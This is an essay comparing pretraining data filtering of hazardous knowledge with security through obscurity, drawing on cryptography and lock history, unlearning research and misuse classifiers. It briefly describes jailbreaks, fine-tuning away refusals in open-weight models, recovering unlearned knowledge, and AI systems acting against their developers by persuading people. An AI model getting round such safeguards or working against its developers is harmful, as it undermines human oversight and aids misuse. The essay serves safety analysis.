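# Safety through ignorance compared with security through obscurity

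## How filtering training data differs from teaching a model to refuse

Data filtering removes chosen material from a language model's training data before training begins. In AI safety, that material is hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons. The hope is that a model that never saw such text will be of little use to someone seeking that knowledge, however cleverly they ask. "Safety through ignorance" is a name for this hope. It invites comparison with security through obscurity, the practice of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or where it is weak. Security engineers have distrusted that practice for well over a century.

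Filtering is in commercial use. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material while keeping general coding skills. Developers of biological models also filter training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice in that field and gives the example of Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

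Filtering might keep a model from learning something because the model gets its knowledge from the text it is trained on. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets these weights. For each passage, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, which makes that token more likely. The model picks up facts through these adjustments, so after training on thousands of sentences about mitochondria, it gives "powerhouse of the cell" a high probability. It learns the contents of virology papers in the same way.

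A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights but apparently changes the stored knowledge rather little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of filtering for safety, quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. It also cites several earlier experiments in which a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning, or fewer, undid the safeguards that developers had added after pretraining. If a model learns the knowledge during pretraining and later training mostly covers it up, the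 pretraining data is the obvious place to intervene.

### What a filtering pipeline does

Most companies that filter do not explain how. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the several leading developers they listed as having mentioned filtering for harmful content gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Two teams did publish their methods in August 2025. O'Brien's team was from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The other team was at Anthropic, and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes its attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

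Before filtering, someone has to decide what counts as hazardous. Both teams relied on *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions that sorts knowledge into colored levels. Red is the hazard itself, such as a recipe for smallpox. Green is ordinary biology worth keeping. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and techniques such as reverse genetics, which someone would need to reach red knowledge. The questions test only yellow knowledge, so a filter built around the benchmark targets a proxy, on the theory that a model without yellow knowledge cannot reach red. Using this proxy makes the research safer to do and publish but leaves the theory mostly untested. Drawing the line for a real product is harder, and O'Brien and colleagues say they did not attempt it and took the benchmark as given.

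Next, O'Brien's team screened the documents by keyword. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the yellow topics, then searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91.6 percent of the pretraining documents, passed with no further check. The search is simple string matching, so it takes little compute, which matters when a dataset holds hundreds of millions of documents.

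A keyword screen cannot distinguish a paper on enhancing a pathogen from a hospital leaflet that mentions two pathogens. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a flagged document is the unwanted kind. O'Brien's team trained theirs on 198,184 labeled documents, with experts labeling the biology. It took less than one percent of the computing power used to train the model itself. Chen and colleagues skipped the keyword screen in their final version and scored every document with a classifier.

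The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more hazardous material, but also more harmless science. Chen and colleagues tested a range of thresholds and reported that 0.939 was a good compromise. At that setting, the filtered model's accuracy on the harmful-knowledge questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction. The effect is real, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. It scored 8.7 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing on a four-choice test, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points.

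Choosing the classifier was harder than choosing the threshold. The Anthropic team's most accurate classifier on artificially generated documents was a large model prompted with a written definition of harm. When the team added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the harmful questions than one trained with no filtering. The team guessed that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

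Then the developer removes the flagged text and usually replaces it, because training on less data would make the model worse for reasons unrelated to the hazard. O'Brien's team built two filters. The strong filter dropped every document that the keyword screen caught, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in a shorter final phase with more science text. In that final phase, the weak filter also used the classifier, which cleared nearly half of the documents the keywords had flagged. As a result, the weak filter dropped only 4.96 percent. The team filled the gap with the cleared documents, which kept the share of science text about the same.

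A finer tool exists as well: *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Training starts only after all this, and it has to start from scratch, which is the main practical drawback. A company can add refusal training to a finished model in a later update, but the effects of a filtering mistake stay in the weights until the next pretraining run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset among the reasons that filtering at full scale is difficult, though it calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities.

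### One request, three safeguards

Suppose a user asks a model for a way to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and means it.

If refusal training is the only protection, the model keeps whatever knowledge it gained in pretraining, but its most likely reply to a harmful request is a refusal. This is a dispositional safeguard, meaning that it makes the model tend to withhold help it could give. The user may then try a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the trained refusal fails to appear. If it works, the answer can be a good one, because the model still has the knowledge. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that the company trains its Claude models to refuse requests about making biological and chemical weapons, but that models remain vulnerable.

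Anthropic added misuse classifiers because of that weakness. A misuse classifier is a separate system that checks both the user's request and the model's answer, and blocks either if it looks harmful. It resembles the classifier used to filter training data, and Chen and colleagues adapted one for that purpose, but it checks conversations while people are using the model, after training is over. The user with the virus now has to get past both the model's refusal and the classifier. An early version held up against thousands of hours of attempts by hired testers, but it also blocked many innocent questions. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* still acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

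Classifiers and trained refusals both depend on who runs the model. On the company's own servers, every request passes through the classifier, and the user has no access to the weights. Once the weights are public, the user can run the model without a classifier and fine-tune the refusals away. Maiwald and colleagues write that most safeguards become brittle at that point.

A filtered model with no other protection does not refuse a harmful request. It answers, but the answer is probably vague or wrong wherever the missing documents would have mattered. A jailbreak gains the user nothing, because there is no refusal to get around. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, argues that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if it never turns down a request. Filtering is thus a capability safeguard, one that makes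 the model less able to help, and it remains in place when someone downloads the weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction between limiting what a model acquires and teaching a capable model to reject harmful behavior.

The user can still supply the knowledge by pasting a paper into the prompt, connecting the model to a search engine, or fine-tuning it on the missing text. O'Brien's team found that their filtered models could use hazardous information well enough when it was in the prompt.

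Filtering can also leave a model with much of its ability. AsiaOne reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. It could often give competent help to someone trying to break into a computer system, unless a safeguard other than filtering prevented it.

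Filtering also doesn't seem to work on everything a developer might dislike. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, then gave their models safety training. The resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small set of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or eagerness to comply don't depend on any particular document. A model may even need some exposure to bad behavior to learn to avoid it. If this is right, filtering can replace some of what refusal training does about virology, but very little of what it does about tendencies like rudeness.

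Developers can filter a subject out of a model's training data and also train the model to decline questions about it. The study of token-level filtering found that filtered models could still be aligned on the filtered topic.

### The objection, taken apart

Nobody appears to have argued in print that data filtering is a form of security through obscurity. The closest published work, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), is about companies that keep secret how their AI systems work. The argument against filtering has to be reconstructed from its parts, some of which have named advocates. The argument is roughly that a filtered model is safe only as long as nobody gives it the missing text. That text still exists in libraries and on the internet, so the protection amounts to hoping that attackers will not fetch it. Meanwhile, because the model looks safe,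 people believe it is and stop taking other precautions.

That argument makes three claims, and some can be true without the others. Filtering might be easy to undo, but if everyone involved knows this, it creates no false assurance. Or developers might trust filtering too much and still keep every other safeguard in place.

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on filtering, wrote on a forum in the fall of 2026 that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the relevant data or supply it in the prompt. O'Brien (2026) expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve. An earlier commenter on the same forum worried that a model that understands chemistry and reasons well might work out the missing parts for itself, and that the only way to prevent this would be to make the model less capable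 in general. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post in favor of filtering, grants that a capable enough model could look the information up or reinvent it, but predicts that both abilities will arrive later than the dangers filtering would delay. That timing has not held for looking things up, since O'Brien's team was already describing AI agents with web search as increasingly popular by 2025.

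Experiments on models cannot settle whether filtering creates false assurance, because that is a claim about people. Hall and colleagues say that relying on obscurity is risky at best and at worst creates a false sense of security. O'Brien similarly suggests that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and that *Deep Ignorance* may have encouraged them by painting too rosy a picture. There is some support for the second worry. In the University of Oxford (2025) press release, co-author Stephen Casper says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. *Deep Ignorance* itself is more careful, and describes the amount of fine-tuning its models withstood as "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. There is less evidence that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. One person replying to O'Brien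 asked which companies were doing this, and said that open-model developers had published little about filtering. Another participant pointed to Moonshot, whose test results were modest and did not make the headline.

The assurance matters most when a formal argument depends on it. An inability argument holds that a model is safe to release because it cannot do serious harm, whatever its users try. Filtering is a natural way to support this kind of argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to building such arguments, considers filtering and unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge) as ways to control AI systems that might act against their developers. It concludes that arguments based on erasing knowledge must be combined with others, since a system could get its way by persuading people, which requires no special facts.

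The remaining claim is that filtering leads developers to relax their other safeguards. This would be risk compensation, which means taking less care because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. The argument for this claim is mostly a reconstruction. O'Brien comes closest to making it, writing that open-weight developers have barely begun to invest in filtering and seem to have "dropped the ball" on research into sturdier safeguards. But this criticizes developers for safeguards they never built, and doesn't show that any of them relaxed an existing one.

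Risk compensation is more worrying when it affects the decision to publish weights at all. A company that publishes weights permanently loses its misuse classifier, its monitoring and the chance to fix things later. If it publishes a filtered model that it would otherwise have kept on its own servers, filtering has led it to give up all of those protections. Moonshot said that it aims not to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability, so filtering clearly played some part in its thinking about release. The charge of risk compensation depends on whether it would have held back an unfiltered K3.1 Pro, which that statement doesn't establish.

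## Why security engineers distrust obscurity

Comparing filtering with obscurity counts against filtering only if it is bad to rely on obscurity. Security engineers mostly think it is, for reasons that go back to military ciphers. A cipher has a method, such as swapping each letter for another according to a table, and a key, a short piece of information such as a word or number that determines the table for a given message. Everyone agrees that the key has to be secret. The argument about obscurity is over whether it is safe to depend on keeping the method secret too.

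### A cipher that the enemy may capture

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the classic answer in *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in 1883. The paper sets out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This became Kerckhoffs's principle, which people now usually state as the rule that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

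Kerckhoffs started with the people who would use the cipher. A few correspondents exchanging letters for a short time can manage with any number of clever tricks, but an army needs a method that many officers can use for years, and they can't all switch to a new one whenever they like. By "secret" he meant the material parts of the system, such as tables, codebooks and mechanical devices. If too many officers carry the codebook, the enemy might capture it in any battle one of them fights, even if everyone on the staff is honest. He mentions that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. The need for secrecy also more or less restricted encrypted messages to commanders in chief.

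Kerckhoffs applied the rule even to a cipher he thought was strong. An Austrian colonel named Fleissner had improved the grille, a plate with holes in it. The writer lays it over a sheet of paper, writes letters through the holes, then turns it to write more. Kerckhoffs wrote that the improvements seemed to have made the grille undecipherable, but he still judged it unfit for war because it depended on secrecy. Even if it was very hard to break, it might have stayed secure only until someone captured one.

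Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they want. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people who quote the second requirement often forget about changing the key, without which the second requirement makes much less sense. If a key leaks, the officers can agree on a new word and the cipher is as good as before, whereas an army whose secret method leaks has to invent another one, produce the equipment, distribute it and train everyone to use it. Kerckhoffs warned against counting on key changes in the middle of a long campaign, but changing a key is still far easier than changing the whole system.

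Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought he was asking for too much. They said wartime orders matter for three or four hours, so a cipher only has to stay unbroken that long. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He also pointed out that a codebreaker who has worked out one message can immediately read every later one until someone changes the key.

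### Assuming the worst about the enemy

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, built the same assumption into a mathematical theory of ciphers in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, writes the encrypted message E as

E = Tᵢ M

where M is the original message, i is the key, and Tᵢ is the transformation that this key selects. A secrecy system is the whole family of transformations T₁, T₂, ..., Tₘ, together with the probability that the sender picks each one. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the family and the probabilities, and lacks only the value of i.

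A system with a single transformation T has no secrecy once the enemy knows T. There is no key to guess, so the enemy can apply the inverse to the encrypted message E and recover the original, M = T⁻¹E. Anyone whose only protection is a hidden method is in the same position once the method gets out.

Shannon considers the obvious objection, which is that real codebreakers often don't know what system they are facing. His first answer is that the theory can treat this uncertainty as part of the key. Suppose a codebreaker can't tell which of three kinds of cipher the sender used. The choice among the three then becomes the first part of the key, and the ordinary key is the rest. Counting this way shows how little the hidden choice is worth. If the three kinds have similar numbers of keys, hiding the choice multiplies the possibilities by about three, whereas a simple substitution alphabet already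 has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. (A huge number of keys isn't enough either. Shannon estimates that about 30 letters of encrypted English are enough to determine the solution to a simple substitution.)

His other answer is that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is also realistic in the long run, because a designer has to expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. A secret method could still give real protection for a while, and how long depends on the case.

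### Nobody reports the hole they came in through

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the principle to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they call it open design and list it as one of eight design principles. Protection should depend on keys or passwords rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works, because keys and passwords are easier to protect. The passage was still used in teaching in 2017, when Levchenko reproduced the original page in *Principles*, the slides for a university course on computer security.

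Like Kerckhoffs, security engineers argue that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. They add that if the protection doesn't depend on a secret design, many people can examine the design without creating a risk by doing so. A skeptical customer can also check it instead of taking the seller's word.

Outside reviewers matter more in security than in most engineering because, as Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) explain in *Principles of Computer System Design*, ordinary use reveals very little about whether a system is secure. If Alice is supposed to be able to read a file and can't, she complains, and the designer learns about the mistake. But Lucifer has no reason to tell anyone that he can read a file he shouldn't. The designer therefore has to look for holes, with as much help as possible. Keeping the design secret cuts off most of that help, and attackers may still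 find the holes and be the only people who know about them.

Saltzer and Kaashoek write that violating the principle has almost always led to flawed designs. That's a sweeping claim, and their best example is WEP, an early encryption standard for WiFi that was not quite designed in secret. The committee was open in principle, but members had to pay a substantial fee, which apparently discouraged security researchers from joining. When researchers started to examine the finished standard, they immediately found several problems. The case strongly supports the argument for review, but it also shows that an open process doesn't guarantee that people who can find the flaws will review the design before it is finished.

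Kerckhoffs had seen how a lack of codebreakers could produce false confidence in ciphers. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch from a French military attaché reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading the message without it. His son managed it in a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed the general overconfidence in such ciphers partly on the lack of serious work on breaking them. He wanted the army to adopt only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries were welcome to copy. He thought officers who had learned codebreaking would stop making the mistakes that give keys away.

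By 2008 the principle was routine advice for people who run servers. *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008), published by the US standards institute NIST, lists it among general security principles partly derived from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. The guide's version is that security should not depend on keeping the implementation or its components secret.

### The lock dispute of the 1850s

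The drawback of openness is that attackers can also read what is published. Victorian locksmiths argued about this in public. In April 1851 the American Alfred Charles Hobbs sailed for England to show a New York company's lock at the Great Exhibition in London. According to Gizmodo, he also brought a small trunk of picks and other tools to prove that his competitors' locks weren't good enough. Hobbs opened the two most respected locks in the country, Chubb's "detector" lock and the Bramah lock, whose inventor had once declared an earlier version impossible to open with any instrument.

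Hobbs's method was to put pressure on the bolt, so that the moving parts inside the lock bound against it, and then to feel for each part and shift it until it gave way. The method exploits the lock's design, so it also works on other locks of the same design. A householder who loses a key can change to another lock of the same type with a new key, but protecting against Hobbs's method takes a lock with a different mechanism.

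Two years later, Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* defended open discussion of weak locks. Many well-meaning people worried that such discussion would teach dishonest people how to be dishonest. The book replied that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". If so, silence keeps only honest owners from learning that their locks are bad, and they are the ones who need to know. Hobbs was selling a rival product and stood to gain from the publicity, but the argument depends on whether the rogues really did know, not on his motives.

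There is some evidence that many lock-pickers did not know the method before Hobbs made it public. Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* prints a complaint that very few people had known it, fortunately for the nation's safes, until Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England with the right tools and dexterity. Yet the same passage says that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier. Both could easily be true, because a technique can be in a famous reference book for two decades and still be obscure in practice if hardly anyone looks it up and tries it before someone demonstrates it in front of the newspapers.

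A modern study of software gives the complaint more support. *Rudimentary Treatise* assumed that publication adds little to what attackers know. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* tested a similar claim by comparing attacks on flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with attacks on flaws that had limited disclosure. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. So at least some attackers learn from what defenders publish. But this result is about how to release news of particular flaws, and it gives no reason to think that a design would be safer if nobody had reported its flaws to anyone.

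Security organizations have largely settled on a compromise between secrecy and disclosure. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe how CERT, a US body that documents software vulnerabilities, tells the vendor about a flaw first, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the flaw and the fix together. Secrecy is useful here because it is temporary and the vendor uses the time to repair the flaw. Keeping a flaw secret for decades would achieve little unless someone was also working on a fix.

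### When secrecy does help

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge in a footnote that people with a military background never fully accepted open design. These critics generally agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on ignorance, but some wanted to keep the design secret because secrecy makes breaking in harder and, in particular, makes the intruder more likely to be caught. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's second requirement, because a designer can assume that the enemy will learn the method, make the system strong enough to survive that, and still keep the method secret.

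In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a computer security mailing list, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) contrasts the engineers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships. In the paper itself, he tries to work out when each is right by considering how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the paper, lists the four cases that result.

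| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |

In the military case, the defenders are an organized group who can recognize one another and follow orders. They can improve their defenses in secret, so publication mostly helps the enemy. Open-source software, by contrast, has many scattered users. Nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order users to install a fix, so publishing the problem may be the only way to get it fixed. In the information-sharing case, disclosure has large benefits and large harms, so the choice of whom to tell matters a great deal. The public-domain case covers facts whose release changes little for either side.

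Swire then argues that computers so often fall on the open-source side mostly because attackers can repeat their attacks. A hidden defense works best against the first attack. Soldiers may fall into a covered pit they don't know about, but the next group will walk around it if anyone has got back to warn them. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms face attackers who can easily try again and again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of exposing a hidden weakness, the chance that it stays hidden through 500 independent attempts, which may take only a few seconds on the internet, is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent.

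How much attackers learn from each attempt also matters. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire gives this its own variable, L, though the model only ranks its variables as high or low. Secrecy greatly helps those who carry out surveillance. A suspect who doesn't know about a wiretap learns nothing from being overheard, and so has no reason to change phones. With software, L can be high, and other attackers can soon have what one attacker learns. A single person who finds a weakness can write a program that exploits it and give the program to thousands of people, who can then attack with almost no effort even though they could never have found the weakness themselves.

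Not all the engineers on the mailing list were persuaded. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's claim that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. He pointed out that people will notice if their chair disappears but may not notice if their computer is hacked. Swire's model, at least in summary, seems to give this too little weight, because a defender who doesn't notice the loss of a secret will go on relying on it. When Swire suggested that a program might freeze under attack, Aitel replied that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary and never needs more than one copy. Swire answered that this fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has only occasional access to it. Each was right about the kind of software he had in mind. An attacker who owns a copy can experiment on it in private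 indefinitely, but when the program runs on someone else's server, the server's owner can limit the attacker's experiments and may be monitoring them.

*Security by Obscurity*, on Princeton's CITP Blog, agreed that secrecy makes more sense when probing a system is impossible, expensive or pointless, but argued that Swire had slightly missed the point of the slogan. If the slogan comes from Kerckhoffs, it is narrower than it sounds. His second requirement is that a system must not depend on its method being secret, whereas Swire's model is about whether to reveal the method.

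### Obscurity on top of something sound

In NIST's server guide, Scarfone and colleagues tell administrators that security shouldn't depend on secrecy, but they also advise them to hide some information. Public-facing servers should not announce which software and version they are running. Administrators should also consider giving directories and files unusual names, because many attack tools and worms look only in the default places. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the version deters novices and some malicious software, but that skilled attackers will identify the server anyway. Unusual names won't stop a determined attacker either, but they slow the attacker down, and the failed attempts to find the default files make an attack easier to detect.

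This is consistent, because the same guide also tells administrators to fix known flaws, remove software they don't need and restrict who can read each file. Those protections remain even if an attacker learns every directory name, since the hidden names only added some work. On a server with no other protection, the same names would be the kind of obscurity that Kerckhoffs objected to, and one leaked list would give an attacker access to everything.

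Under the guide's work factor principle, the added work is enough when breaking in takes more effort than the gain is worth to the attacker. Obscurity can add to that effort, but an estimate based on the first attacker may be far too high for later ones, who can skip the search if the first publishes the directory names.

All of this suggests four questions to ask about any safeguard:

1. What has to stay unknown for it to work?
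2. Unknown to whom?
3. What happens when those people find out?
4. Can the defender replace what they found out, and at what cost?

A good password does well on these questions. Only the password has to stay unknown, to everyone except its owner. Someone who learns it can get into one account until the owner changes it, which takes a minute. The French army's codebook did badly because the secret was a whole book held by many officers, and losing one copy meant replacing all of them. For the Bramah lock, the second question mattered most. The method of picking it had been in print for years, but the safes were protected because very few thieves had read about it and learned to do it. Once Hobbs had made the method famous, an owner who kept the key as carefully as ever would still need to buy a new lock.

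## Whether a filtered model depends on secrecy

Security through obscurity depends on keeping attackers ignorant of some part of a system, such as a codebook or a lock. Filtering instead keeps knowledge of a hazard out of the model by removing documents from its training data. An attacker who has read everything about how the developer built the filter still has a model that was not trained on those documents.

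### Publishing the filter

O'Brien and colleagues published nearly everything about their filtered models. They released the filtering and evaluation code, along with 18 models, some filtered and some not. Their paper gives the classifier's thresholds and 100 randomly chosen terms from the 6,178-term keyword list, including "viral assembly" and "newcastle disease virus". Someone who reads the list learns which subjects the filtered models are probably weak on, but reading it doesn't change the weights, so the models get no better at virology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several open-dataset projects that have also released the pipelines they used to select their data.

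O'Brien's team did withhold one item, their dataset of filtered pretraining data, "in an abundance of caution". By this they presumably mean the documents that the filter removed, which an attacker could use to fine-tune the model on what it lacks. But withholding them hides rather little, because the team also hosts the original training data, with about 410 million entries for pretraining and 89 million for the final phase, and labels both sets as unfiltered. Anyone who runs a similar filter over them should be able to collect much of the same material. Publishing a filter therefore saves an attacker some work in finding hazardous documents, although it doesn't restore any of the missing knowledge to the model.

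Keeping a filter secret might help only until training ends. Before training, someone who knew exactly how the filter worked could write documents that get past it and post them where the developer's web crawler would find them. Companies that stay silent about their filters after releasing a model can't claim that secrecy is needed for the protection to work, and their customers have to take their word that the filter works.

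### Refused, suppressed and absent knowledge

A model may fail to give a hazardous answer because refusal training makes it decline, because unlearning has suppressed the answer, or because filtering kept the answer out of its training data. A refusal is easy to recognize, but an unlearned model and a filtered one can look the same, since both give vague or wrong answers.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability that the model assigns to each token of a hazardous passage. Another common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. RMU trains the model to produce activations close to a random vector for hazardous text and roughly the same activations as before for harmless text. Circuit breaking,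 which O'Brien's team compared with filtering, similarly pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original direction.

Whether any of this removes knowledge depends on what removal means. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

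I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Zero means that if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the final weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Refusal training leaves information in a model's weights and doesn't try to remove it. Unlearning does try, but Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that the methods they tested had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

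Work published in 2026 mostly supports this. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* sorts unlearning methods into three levels and puts most gradient-based ones at the lowest, where the model no longer gives the answer to ordinary prompts but may still have the knowledge. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that, in models that handle both images and text, unlearning erases facts added by fine-tuning much faster than facts from pretraining. Tests that fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

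A filtered model meets the definition almost by construction. If no training document gives the date and nothing else implies it, the date cannot affect the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise argues that filtering is uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that contains little that would help with the biothreat questions. The filtered models did no better on those questions afterward, but circuit breaking, applied to a model trained on unfiltered data, quickly stopped working. The new text can't have taught that model the answers, so the knowledge must have been in its weights already.

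Fine-tuning on text about the missing subject gives similar results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models were, so it looked more ignorant. But its error fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually.

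So the charge of obscurity fits unlearning much better than it fits filtering. Unlearning is like keeping a sensitive file on a server under one of the unusual names that NIST's guide recommends, while filtering is like never uploading the file. The developer of an unlearned model has already handed over the knowledge, so an attacker needs only a way to expose it. An unlearned model is also more misleading than one that refuses, because people can tell from a refusal that the knowledge may be there. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), a study of unlearning in what appear to be classification models, reports that a model can score 0 percent on the forgotten material and still be fully restorable.

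Real filters miss more than the definition assumes. The keyword screen that O'Brien's team built caught about 98 percent of the relevant documents in tests, so it missed a few, and a model may not need many to learn the material. *Shaping capabilities* gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose training documents were in English but occasionally contained a French phrase. Researchers could still get it to produce basic French.

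Having nothing hidden in the weights also doesn't make a model hard to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on text with medical documents filtered out. For some models, they also interrupted training every 50 steps to run one step of gradient ascent on a portion of the removed documents. At the largest size, undoing this combination took about 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. Yet by Deeb and Roger's definition, the combination is probably further from true ignorance, because the removed documents helped to set the weights. For example, a model trained to avoid "1948" reveals the answer to anyone who notices which year it avoids. Whether a model hides anything is therefore a separate question from how much work an attacker has to do.

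### A comparison with data minimization

Data minimization, the principle that an organization should collect and keep only the personal data it needs, may be a better analogy for filtering than security through obscurity. A clinic that never recorded its patients' religion can't leak it in a hack, even if the design of its database is public, so this protection doesn't depend on secrecy.

The analogy works well when an attacker has only the model, but less well when the attacker also has other material.

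A database only returns what someone put into it, whereas a model can generalize. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with their largest protein model trained without viral proteins or their close relatives. They fine-tuned it only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved, closing 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33 percent on another. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. For the more basic task of predicting missing parts of a protein, the models relied mainly on data from the viral family in question and did not readily generalize from other families. How much a model can infer seems to depend a lot on the task.

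The other problem with the clinic comparison is that the clinic may be the only place that would have recorded a patient's religion. If it never asked, a thief who breaks in won't find it there and may have nowhere else to look. Virology papers, however, are in thousands of libraries, and those copies remain when a developer leaves the papers out of a model's training data.

Data minimization suggests a useful design for models that a company runs on its own servers. The principle allows an organization to keep what it needs, and some users, such as vaccine researchers, need hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter the model and put the sensitive material in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. This design relies on the filtered model's ability to use text that someone supplies, which is a weakness when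 the weights are public. The company can also cut off one user's access immediately without retraining the model. Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be similarly easy to change.

### The missing facts still exist

A critic could reasonably reply that even if nothing about the filter has to stay secret, the text it removes has to stay out of the attacker's reach. The protection therefore lasts only as long as that text is hard to find and use.

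The last of the four questions is whether the defender can replace what has got out, and filtering does worse on it than most of the safeguards that Kerckhoffs criticized. An army that loses its codebook can print another, at great expense, but a developer can't change a virus's genome after an attacker has found it or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

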